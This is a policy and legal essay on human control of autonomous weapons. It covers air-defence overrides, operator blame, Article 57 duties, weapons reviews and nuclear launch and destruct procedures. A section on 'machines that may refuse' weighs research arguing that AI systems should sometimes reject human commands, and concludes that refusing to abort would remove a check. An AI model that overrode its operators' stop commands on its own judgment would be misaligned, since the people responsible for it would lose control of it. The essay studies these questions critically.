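The analogy is weakest on consent, because a patient makes decisions about their own body, while a commander makes them about other people's lives. Devitt considers a milder version of this worry, that a commander who runs no physical risk may take the process less seriously, and replies that commanders do risk legal liability and lasting moral injury. Those risks may well keep commanders careful, but the people a mistake would kill still have not consented. An advance control directive is really an order, so its justification has to come from the law of war and not from the autonomy of the person who signs it.

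A doctor or relative reading a medical directive can also see that the patient's situation differs from the one it describes and ask what the patient would have wanted, but nobody has that role with a weapon. A patient who is still lucid can revoke the directive, whereas a commander could revoke the decision after launch only through a command link.

As with a medical directive, permission to launch a weapon is only as good as the information behind it. A directive may be invalid if someone misled the patient, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the facts can't be fully responsible. According to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war with Iran that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. If that is right, the error predated the launch, and an override would have helped only if someone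 had checked the site again.

The case supports putting more effort into the early decision, but it also casts doubt on how calmly commanders make that decision in a real war. According to NOTUS, Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners may have prepared many of those targets long before. Even so, it is hard to see how a commander could consult maps and lawyers before each launch at that pace.

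### Circumstances nobody foresaw

Even a well-informed permission covers only the circumstances that the person giving it had in mind. Devitt acknowledges this, citing the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Soldiers can depart from a plan that no longer fits, and Devitt thinks autonomous systems need to be agile as well. But this creates a difficulty for the proposal, because the more freely a weapon adapts, the less its commander can foresee what it will do and the less the advance permission covers.

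Defenders of the pre-launch view have a better answer: let the permission lapse as soon as events leave the range the commander foresaw. The Pentagon's requirement to terminate or ask for input works this way. It can catch anything the weapon can measure, such as the time, its own position or an unexpected number of objects in view, but not a bus that has gone back to civilian use and looks the same.

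Without a link to the weapon, a commander can guard against such changes only by making them unlikely, which means keeping the permission short and the area nearly empty. A missile that flies for a few minutes over open water can meet those conditions, but a drone that searches a town all night can't, so its commander would need either a link to it or a different weapon.

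## Two cases against relying on an override

A link to the weapon helps only if the person using it can use it well. Some critics doubt that anyone can, because the crew has a stop button but too little time and understanding to know when to press it. Others fear that a person will press it at the wrong moment and stop a machine that was right. Both groups draw on research into human error, but they want very different rules.

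### A stop button nobody can use

Militaries have tested the idea of a supervising crew for longer in air defences than in most other weapons. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-range guns and missiles, eleven protect a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The catalogue covers systems from the main producing countries since the 1970s, including three types involved in airliner shootdowns and two that campaigners had considered unproblematic, the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome. For each system, Bode and Watts looked at how upgrades had extended the automation and, where they could find figures, how fast the system reacts and how many targets it can handle at once.

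In automatic mode, several of the close-range systems reportedly engage a target about six seconds after detecting it. In that time the crew would have to notice the engagement, judge it and stop it. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex" roles. Operators have little to do until something goes wrong, and then they must judge whether the computer is wrong, perhaps without knowing how it reached its decision.

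The catalogue alone can't prove this. It relies on manufacturers' publicity, official releases, press reports and older databases, and Bode and Watts call its entries indicative rather than definite. Outsiders seldom know the rules of engagement, and a system that can fire by itself may rarely do so. The six seconds are the machine's reaction time, and a wider radar network may have warned the crew of a raid well before then.

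In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives better evidence, drawn from more than 35 years of work on the Patriot air defence missile as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. Patriot's automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement, although the operator can halt one before launch or abort the missile in flight. The engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system built to fight a nuclear missile salvo at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly.

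Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before systems such as Patriot use lethal fire, according to Bode and Watts, but nobody has defined the phrase. In Hawley's experience, developers and users believe they have human control even if that means little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, an Army general asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at staying vigilant in this way, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice.

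This account is Hawley's alone, but he had set out the risks in an unpublished paper in 1992, 11 years before the shootdowns. The Army later changed its training and accepted that the system can be wrong. By 2017 the courses were not much longer, and crews still made similar errors in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

Bode and Watts also worry that if states have accepted nominal supervision in air defence for decades, they may come to regard it as the normal standard for other weapons. Singapore came close to doing so when it appealed to air defence at the Geneva talks.

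### Blame without control

When an override fails, the person who held it may still take the blame. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed, bought and deployed it.

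Hawley gives the example of one of the 2003 shootdowns, after which an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer directing the Patriot units for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Hawley also doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a friendly jet.

The problem also occurs outside missile systems. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, recounts how the US Navy initially blamed the crew of the USS John McCain for a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), which classifies the ways human oversight can fail, likewise concludes that the causes are often outside the person's control and warns lawmakers against "scapegoating".

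None of this excuses a careless operator. Crootof and colleagues accept that someone may fairly be held responsible if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. This test is useful for investigators, but it complicates Stop Killer Robots' argument that responsibility requires control, because a nominal override can make a person answerable, at least to a board of inquiry, without giving them control.

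### What trains, reactors and medical devices teach

Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers too often add a human to a system without deciding what that human is for. They list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over after a breakdown, slowing the system down and bearing the blame. Each role requires different powers. A person can bear the blame just by being present, but must be able to change the result to correct errors.

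They recommend regulating the person and the machine together, and give three American examples. The railway rules are the most detailed. Designers of equipment that automatically stops a train must give the operator adequate warning before the operator has to act, and timely feedback on what the automation is doing and why. The designers must also keep the operator "in the loop" for at least thirty minutes at a time, which should help prevent over-reliance on the machine. The screen may use no more than seven colours and must show time-critical information in the centre.

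Nuclear regulators put most of the detail in guidance. Since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, certain applicants for a reactor construction permit have had to submit a control room design that reflects the latest research on human performance. They must also show that they will set up a programme to improve emergency procedures and operator training. The guidelines for reviewing such designs run to 563 pages and include a section on automation. Manufacturers of certain medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively as designed and labelled.

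A minor railway rule may be the most useful one for weapons. It requires companies to document their assumptions about human performance in a form they can later compare with experience in service. A weapons programme that assumed a crew would spot a false target within ten seconds would have to write that down, and exercises would show whether it was true.

Crootof and colleagues caution that all three examples come from fields with expert agencies and heavy regulation, and that not all of them involve automation. Weapons also differ from trains in other ways. Trains run every day and nobody tries to deceive their operators, so evidence about human performance builds up quickly. The railway regulator is also separate from the railway companies, whereas the Pentagon reviews its own weapons.

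### Ban the weapon or prove the override

People who agree that many overrides exist mainly on paper still disagree about the remedy. Bode and Watts support a treaty with meaningful human control as a central obligation. An operator would have to understand the situation, how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, and be able to question the machine's choice as well as abort. They regard these conditions as hard limits on what states may develop. Applied strictly, the conditions could rule out the automatic mode of some close-range defences in their catalogue, which ships rely on when a missile is seconds away.

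Hawley would keep such systems. A crew that insisted on checking every engagement could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. Hawley proposes that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and train longer on difficult cases, and that developers be allowed to redesign a weapon when tests go badly. Human Rights Watch favors a mix of bans and controls, which puts it between the two positions.

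The best reply to these critics is that a poor check can still be better than none. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan computer system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, against 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and a 44 per cent error rate is still dreadful, but the reviewers seem to have spared many innocent people. Studies of shootdowns may also make overrides look worse than they are, because an engagement that a crew stops in time leaves no wreckage to investigate.

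But a weak check can do harm if commanders rely on it and take less care before launch. Armies could test the check by inserting false targets into long, realistic exercises without warning the crews. If crews stopped most of the wrong engagements in time, even after hours of boredom, there would be much less reason to doubt the override for that weapon. If they caught hardly any, the army should stop counting the override as a safeguard.

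### When stepping in makes things worse

The other doubt applies even when the override equipment works perfectly. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, argues that asking someone to monitor a weapon until impact often invites human error. Some weapons carry cameras that let a pilot adjust the aim, or divert the weapon, almost until it hits. But the pilot must decide under stress, in very little time, and with more information than a person can reliably absorb.

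In one of the essay's examples, from 1994, American fighters patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident. By contrast, a Tomahawk cruise missile can hit a mapped building from over 1,000 miles away, and more accurately than a pilot could.

The essay therefore proposes certification at two levels. Senior people would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it is. Engineers would then have to show that the weapon can respond to unexpected events, resist hacking, and identify and engage that target better than a human could in similar circumstances. The author would also end American arms manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. The author thinks armed forces would have a duty to use any weapon that passed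 such a test for moving targets.

The essay's other example shows a gap in this scheme. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because planners had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse about 500 yards away. A certified weapon would have hit the building just as accurately. An override could have saved the embassy only if someone had noticed the mistake while the bomb was falling.

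The author did not think weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets were close to passing. The essay concedes that engineers did not know how to test such systems for every kind of error or predict when one would misidentify an object. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but better performance alone doesn't prove that such a weapon would pass.

### Machines that may refuse

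If the machine's judgement is sometimes better, perhaps it should be able to reject a human command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) makes a general case for this, though not for weapons. In one example, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to cross at a green light while a driver is running the red, and the robot should stay where it is.

They would require the machine to justify every refusal, and they specify which refusals users may override. Users may insist on a command that endangers only themselves, but not on one that endangers other people, who haven't consented to the risk. Users may also insist on something illegal or unethical if they understand what they are doing and accept liability. In an emergency, they may override a refusal that protects the machine itself or merely saves effort.

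These rules fit weapons badly. A weapon is meant to endanger other people, so a literal ban on endangering them would stop it from working. And a commander can't make an unlawful strike acceptable by offering to take the blame.

It also matters which command the weapon refuses. If a drone refuses to attack because it detects an ambulance, it adds a check to the commander's decision. Refusing to abort removes a check, and the drone may refuse because of the same error that makes the abort necessary. If it has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher, for example, its sensor data will make the abort command appear wrong. It therefore seems safer to let weapons refuse to attack but not refuse to stop, though there may be exceptions, such as when an abort would bring the weapon down on a crowd. Aviation has had to settle a similar conflict between people and collision-avoidance systems.

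Slavkovik and colleagues also describe a driverless car that won't hand over control at night because too many accidents have happened when people took the wheel then. This is the right kind of reason, because it rests on a record of how such interventions turned out.

### What certification would have to show

Before an army gives up an override on these grounds, it needs evidence that the weapon errs less often than the person would in the same circumstances, including when an enemy is trying to deceive it. The army should also compare the weapon alone with the weapon and a person together, because the person may still catch some of the weapon's mistakes.

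Suppose a weapon carries out 1,000 engagements and 20 of them are mistakes. A crew that stops half of the mistakes prevents ten wrong strikes. If it also stops 5 per cent of the 980 correct engagements, it lets 49 real targets go. That would be catastrophic for a ship under missile attack, but if drones are hunting military trucks near a town, sparing ten civilian vehicles may justify letting 49 trucks escape. The fear of bad interventions is therefore much more convincing for defences against incoming fire than for attacks that a crew can repeat later.

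The best reply to certification is mainly that an average can also hide the worst case. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a complex weapon can interact with its surroundings in too many ways for anyone to test them all, and that every copy may have the same fault. If 100 pilots each had a 2 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, they would average two mistakes per mission. If 100 identical drones shared a flaw that made all of them miss their proper targets on one mission in a hundred, they would average only one. The drones would pass the better-than-human test, but they would make a hundred mistakes on the mission where the flaw appeared, and an enemy who discovered it could trigger it on every mission.

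Scharre prefers to have a person authorise each engagement, so someone can halt a failing weapon before it does more damage. This works best when the weapon stops and waits for an answer. If it keeps operating unless someone intervenes, Scharre expects a delay between the failure and the correction, and Hawley's experience suggests it could be long.

Ordinary testing shows only how a weapon performs under conditions like those of the trials. If it makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate under those conditions is below one in 1,000, but they learn nothing about how it would handle a decoy that the enemy invents later. A more convincing test would give an opposing team a copy of the weapon, time to study it and freedom to try any trick, then compare the results with and without a crew able to intervene. If the crew's interventions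 did more harm than good even then, the army would have a sound reason to remove the override from that weapon for that kind of mission. It would have to repeat the test whenever the software changed or the enemy found a new trick.

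## Does the law of war require the power to cancel an attack?

An army that could prove a weapon performed better without an override would still have to ask whether the law allows it to give up the override. The most relevant rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, as a hospital does. The same applies if the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage.

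The article puts three broader rules into practice. Distinction requires a force to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of feasible precautions requires a force to take the steps that are practically possible in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations, to avoid or at least reduce civilian harm.

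The treaty's clause on cancelling an attack doesn't specify who must cancel it, whereas the neighbouring clause on planning addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol applied the cancelling clause mainly to the people carrying out the attack. The clause also doesn't mention feasibility, but Rule 19 in the ICRC's list of customary rules requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. Customary rules arise from states' general practice and bind even states that never joined the treaty.

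"Apparent" is also vague because it leaves open who must notice. The Government of Canada's *Chapter 5*, part of a military manual, requires Canadian forces to call off an attack if they "become aware" that the target is protected, which ties the duty to what a person knows. If a drone's camera records a bus but nobody is watching the screen, it is hard to argue that anyone has become aware of it.

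### States outside the protocol

The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Türkiye and Iran are not parties to the protocol, while Russia, China, Britain and France are. Custom still binds the non-parties, but they have more room to dispute what it requires. Israel's Supreme Court treated proportionality as customary law in its 2006 ruling on targeted killings. *Command Responsibility* (2021), citing the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, notes that the United States supports many of the protocol's provisions because they match long-standing American practice or rest on custom. But *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I* points out that no single authoritative list shows which provisions these are.

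The manual's treatment of doubtful targets has moved closer to the protocol's. Since July 2023, according to the Department of Defense, the manual has described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers feasible precautions to verify targets. American practice is harder to interpret because, as Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) observes, the manual's section on precautions also covers steps that American forces often take beyond what the law requires. An American crew that calls off a strike may therefore be following policy rather than a rule that Washington considers binding.

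American doctrine doesn't let a commander use military necessity to justify breaking the law. The manual's chapter on principles, reprinted in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), rejects that defence because states already took the demands of war into account when they wrote the rules. A target's importance counts in judging whether civilian harm is excessive, but it can't justify an attack if the harm is still excessive.

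### A duty to act, or a duty to stay able to act

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel an attack binds only people who are able to cancel it. Nobody thinks a gunner breaks the law if a car unexpectedly drives into the impact area while the shell is in the air. By the same logic, a commander who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled breaks no rule, as long as they made a proper assessment before launch.

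Several legal arguments support this view. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* treats precautions as an analysis to complete before using force, and finds no violation if an autonomous weapon's design and use comply with all of them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. The United States has taken a compatible position in Geneva. It accepts that people can't delegate legal responsibility to machines, but opposes fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

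The narrow reading creates a bad incentive. If only people who can see and stop a mistake have a duty to stop it, an army could reduce its legal exposure by buying weapons with no camera and no receiver.

On a broader reading, a force may not choose a weapon that makes the duty impossible to perform when it has a workable alternative. The ICRC takes roughly this view in its December 2025 paper. It argues that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse the failure to take a precaution that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the rules "may require" the commander to use it. The same could apply to a choice between two autonomous weapons if only one allows rapid intervention. The ICRC also holds that advance instructions or a built-in shut-off do not satisfy the duty of precaution by themselves.

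The broader reading rests mainly on a different clause, Article 57(2)(a)(ii), which requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons and methods. This makes the two readings easier to reconcile than they first appear. The most convincing interpretation seems to be that failing to cancel an attack after launch does not break the law if cancelling was impossible, but the commander may already have broken it by choosing a weapon that nobody could stop when a better one was available.

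The law of war doesn't require every weapon to have a command link, because the commander must minimise civilian harm and a link is only one way to do so. Suppose planners expect a civilian vehicle to come within the blast radius of a large munition on one mission in 20, and expect the operator to abort in half of those cases, leaving a risk of one in 40. A smaller munition without a link might reduce the risk to one in 50 because its blast is smaller. It would then be the better choice under the law, even though nobody could stop it after launch. The ICRC doesn't insist on a link either, but if users can't deactivate a weapon in time, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with self-deactivation as a backup.

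### Other ways to keep control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, says the law requires a weapon's user to have "reasonable certainty" about what it will do in an attack and to be able to limit its effects as the law requires. The study describes three kinds of control: limits on the weapon's task, targets, area and time; control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out; and supervision that lets a person intervene where necessary. An army can fence off the area around a gun at its own base but can't close a road behind enemy lines, so an attacking force has to rely more on supervision and on limits on the weapon itself.

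The legal scholar Trabucco spreads responsibility more widely, dividing human control among designers, commanders and operators. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises the argument, which Trabucco makes in a three-part series in International Law Studies. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop engagements that risk breaking the law, but in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. A commander's limits on area, time and targets can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. This argument is persuasive for errors that someone could have foreseen, but not for civilians who arrive unexpectedly after launch.

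Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use the legal objections to autonomous weapons, and concerns about accountability and human dignity, to work out what would make human control more than a formality. A differentiated version of this approach would require different levels of control for different weapons. By default, people would keep a high degree of control over selecting and engaging targets, partly so they could act as a fail-safe when the machine erred. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

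The differentiated rule would go further than existing law. At present, a critic of an attack has to show that the commander had a feasible and safer alternative. Under the rule, a state that wanted less human control would first have to persuade other states that the exception was justified.

### When the attack begins

The duty to cancel applies to "an attack", so how long it lasts depends on when the attack starts. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which is easy to apply to a rifle shot but harder to apply to a drone that searches for two hours and then dives for 20 seconds. If the attack starts only when the drone selects a target, the duty does not apply during the search, and a person has only 20 seconds to cancel. The more general duty to take constant care to spare civilians would still apply during the search.

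The ICRC argues that an attack starts at activation, which it defines as the point from which the weapon can select and engage targets on its own. On this view, the duty to cancel applies throughout the weapon's search for targets. Activation can come after launch, for example when an operator flies a drone to the area manually and then switches on its target selection. The ICRC also counts each selection and engagement as a separate attack. A drone that strikes five targets has therefore carried out five attacks, all of which began at activation, and each must be lawful.

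One of the ICRC's reasons is that the 1996 protocol on mines already applies several rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. The other is that people must make the legal assessments, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation. The second reason is overstated, because an operator who supervises the weapon can reassess the attack while the weapon is searching, and the ICRC itself wants weapons designed to allow this. The early starting point still makes sense, because with a later one the duty to cancel would not apply for most of the time in which a person could cancel the attack.

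An early start also makes the decision to activate the weapon more demanding. The commander must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful across the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A newer version of Israel's Harpy can search for up to nine hours, so if its crew activates it at midnight, it may still be searching when children travel to school.

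### A radar and a school bus

Suppose a crew releases a loitering munition against an enemy air-defence radar next to a road. Ten minutes later, a school bus full of children parks beside the radar.

The radar is still a military objective, so striking it doesn't breach the rule of distinction. Whether the expected deaths would be excessive depends partly on what the strike is for. The ICRC accepts that if loitering weapons hit several radars as part of one attack on an air-defence system, the commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack. Destroying this radar might open a route for an air raid, which would make it worth much more than a single radar on a quiet front. But a loitering munition can wait. If the bus is likely to leave in five minutes, suspending the attack would sacrifice little military advantage, unless the raid is about to arrive or the munition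 is running out of fuel.

The table assumes that the harm would be excessive and that the commander had no reason to expect the bus.

| Situation | Only those able to act have a duty | The force must also stay able to act where feasible |
|---|---|---|
| The link works and the operator sees the bus | The operator must abort or suspend the attack | The operator must abort or suspend the attack |
| The link works, but the operator can't see the bus | Probably no breach, because nobody knows about it | Possible breach if the commander could have provided a view, for example from a second drone |
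| There is no link, but the crew had a similar munition with one | No breach | Probable breach by the commander in choosing the weapon |
| There is no link, and the crew had no suitable munition with one | No breach | No breach by the commander |

The case of the operator who can't see the bus is a bigger problem for the narrow reading than it appears in the table. The ICRC holds that commanders must collect up-to-date information until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. If a surveillance drone was already filming the road and nobody passed the pictures to the operator, the force can hardly defend itself by saying that the operator didn't know. A link that gives the operator no view satisfies the broader reading only if a better view wasn't feasible.

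If the munition has no link, it makes no legal difference whether someone sees the bus. Even if a soldier on a nearby hill watched it park and radioed the crew, they could not cancel the attack. Whether anyone broke the law depends on the commander's earlier choice of weapon. The commander could reasonably have chosen a munition without a link because the enemy was jamming every frequency, but not just because it was the easiest to reach.

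If the commander should have expected the bus, however, sending a weapon that nobody can stop may be unlawful on either reading. For example, if the road leads to a school and the crew launches shortly before lessons end, the commander should have counted the children among the likely casualties from the start.

The last row of the table shows a gap in the feasibility rule. The manufacturer could perhaps have fitted a link for a modest sum, but the army didn't order one. Feasibility depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack, so the commander is excused because of a procurement decision made years earlier. Only a review of the weapon before it entered service could have caught the problem.

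### What a weapons review can demand

Article 36 of the protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use. In the ICRC's view, they must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon works, and must review it again after any modification that affects how it selects or engages targets, including changes the software makes to itself through machine learning.

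To do this, reviewers have to examine the design. Trabucco argues that a state can't comply with Article 36 for an AI weapon without examining design choices such as the training data, the software architecture and the operator's interface. Besides checking how aborts performed in tests, reviewers could reasonably ask what the operator would see if a bus parked next to the target.

Reviewers can demand a command link if the weapon's expected use would be unlawful without one. That is probably true of a munition meant to circle for hours over roads near towns. The same munition might pass without a link if the army meant to use it only for short searches over empty desert, and the reviewers could write those limits into its conditions of use. But they can't reject a weapon simply because the manufacturer could have fitted a link, since Article 36 requires them to determine whether using the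 weapon would be illegal, not whether a safer design was possible. A treaty could close this gap by requiring reviewers to ask whether a link was practical and, if so, why the weapon doesn't have one.

Article 36 doesn't require states to publish the results of their weapons reviews, so outsiders can rarely check them. The ICRC considers reviews essential but no substitute for internationally agreed limits. States outside the protocol can also conduct reviews, as the United States does under the Pentagon's directive.

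A review can't determine how commanders will use the weapon. *Out of the loop*, an article in the Harvard National Security Journal, argues that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons altogether, while using others would be unlawful only if it broke the rules on attacks. Reviewers can keep a prohibited weapon out of service. They can set conditions on the use of the others, but a commander might still send the desert munition over a town.

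## Can approval before launch replace control after it?

Governments already accept that nobody can call off a nuclear missile after launch. People control it only beforehand, through codes, keys and procedures that the United States has revised since the 1940s. A defender of autonomous weapons could reasonably ask why a drone should need human control after launch.

The precedent of American nuclear missiles only partly supports the argument that approval before launch can replace control after it. The missiles have no recall mechanism largely because the air force feared that an enemy would use it, not because anyone had shown that prior approval was enough. The approval also covers targets that people chose in advance, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after approval.

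### From the president to the launch crew

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this rule to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. Long before any crisis, planners choose targets, match weapons to them and have lawyers check the options against the law of war. A military aide carries the resulting menu of strikes in a briefcase, the "football", wherever the president goes. A launch then proceeds as follows:

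1. The president picks an option, usually after a conference with advisers, or asks for a new one if there is time.
2. The president proves their identity to a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, with a code on a card known as the "biscuit".
3. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons.
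4. Launch crews take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message.
5. Crews in charge of land-based missiles enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlock them.
6. At the set time, the two officers in each crew turn their keys together.

The last step applies the two-person rule, under which nobody can carry out a critical action alone. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people.

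The coded locks, called permissive action links, are meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage and to stop anyone who gets hold of a warhead from detonating it, according to the online defence journal War on the Rocks. Submarine crews were technically able to launch without contact with the national leadership until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device of this kind to all their missiles. Crews open the locks before launch, so the locks give nobody control over a missile in flight.

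### Who can refuse

No one has a formal veto over a president's order to launch nuclear weapons. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advises the president but is not in the chain of command for a launch. Land-based missiles can also fire when most of their crews refuse. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and "votes" from two crews are enough to launch them.

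When a launch order is genuine, the command system puts enabling the launch ahead of inhibiting it. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, wrote that the system's purpose was to enable such a launch quickly, "not block" it. According to an article from the Arms Control Association, the Air Force's software safeguards make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, but that article is about accidental and unauthorised launches.

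Officers must still refuse an illegal order. Senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are best placed to do so. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer who received an unexpected order should ask the president for more information rather than simply refuse. The Congressional Research Service also expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Crews in underground bunkers can do much less, because they don't know why the president gave the order.

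Informal checks are unreliable. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's state of mind, told officers to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. Knight-Boyle points out that officers further down the chain of command would have had no duty to follow Schlesinger's instruction.

The codes and keys therefore confirm that an order is genuine, but the president and a few people who may or may not object must judge whether it is right. An army that used the same two-key system for its drones would have good protection against a rogue operator but none against a commander who picked the wrong target by mistake.

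### Half an hour at most

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take half that. The table gives the usual estimates for a land-based attack.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | Almost at once |
| Warning officers assess the data and, if the threat looks real, alert the president | A few minutes |
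| Ground radars pick up the missiles | About 10 minutes after launch, depending on where they came from |
| The president hears the options and decides | Less than 10 minutes |
| The command centre sends the order | About 1 minute |
| American land-based missiles fire | About 2 minutes after the order |
| The first attacking warheads land | About 30 minutes after launch |

Submarines take about 15 minutes to fire after the order, according to Blair, cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024). Blair added that there is no way to reverse the order.

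The warning system uses two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radars, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. But if the president decides before the radars have a clear view, the radar check can't inform the decision.

The deadline applies only if the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Submarines would probably survive, so the president can wait. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher notes that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack. Dumbacher also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation at once but have the military carry it out at a set later hour. Until then, the president could presumably still cancel the order. Dumbacher doubts that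 the military would adopt this proposal, because of its effects on deterrence and on allies' confidence.

If a weapon has no abort, a delay before launch partly makes up for it by giving people time to cancel the attack. The delay does little harm when the target will still be there in an hour, but it is useless when the weapon must stop a missile already on its way to a ship.

### Bombers can turn back, missiles can't

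Bombers give commanders another way to delay. They can take off on a warning to avoid being destroyed on the runway, and their crews can turn back on a radio order until they release their weapons. Commanders can therefore launch bombers in response to a doubtful alarm without starting a war, which they cannot do with ballistic missiles because those cannot be recalled after launch.

Test missiles, like space rockets, usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio to destroy them if they stray. Operational missiles have nothing similar. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes the writer Eric Schlosser as saying that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, refused to add such a system because the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. General Power likewise argued that any recall or self-destruct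 mechanism would let enemy agents "dud" the weapons.

The fear was reasonable, because an enemy who could destroy every American missile in flight could attack without fearing retaliation from those missiles. A stray test missile, however, endangers people on the ground, and nobody gains much by destroying it early.

### Frankel's destruct signal

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Frankel (1990) argued that good design could meet this objection. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised to immediately make every effort to disarm or destroy any weapon it launched by accident or without authorisation. Nearly two decades later, the United States still could not do this to a missile in flight. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and defence contractors and found no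 official study of the idea.

Frankel called the missing equipment a "destructive action link". Satellites, radars or sensors near the silos would report every launch to a control centre. If a launch was unauthorised, the centre would send a coded signal through a satellite to a receiver on the part of the missile that carries the warhead. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of only about 12 watts to repeat 50 different codes six times each over ten minutes. The main costs would be the satellites and the changes to the warhead carriers.

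Only people entitled to order a launch could order the destruction. If they delegated launch authority to a lower command, they would have to delegate destruct authority with it. At levels without launch authority, different people would operate the launch and destruct systems, so that a rogue crew couldn't control both.

Stopping the missile would not be enough, because the threatened country might retaliate before it knew the danger had passed. Disarming the warhead would be cheapest, but the other side could not see it happen. A conventional explosion would show up on radar, but a dishonest government might fake one while the warhead flew on. Frankel therefore also considered detonating the warhead at very low nuclear yield, far above the earth, where the other side's satellites could detect the X-rays. This would prove that the warhead had been destroyed, but it would require a nuclear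 explosion.

A cruise missile would be easier to deal with. On receiving the signal, it could disarm itself, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole and climb high enough for radar to detect it.

### A stolen code and other objections

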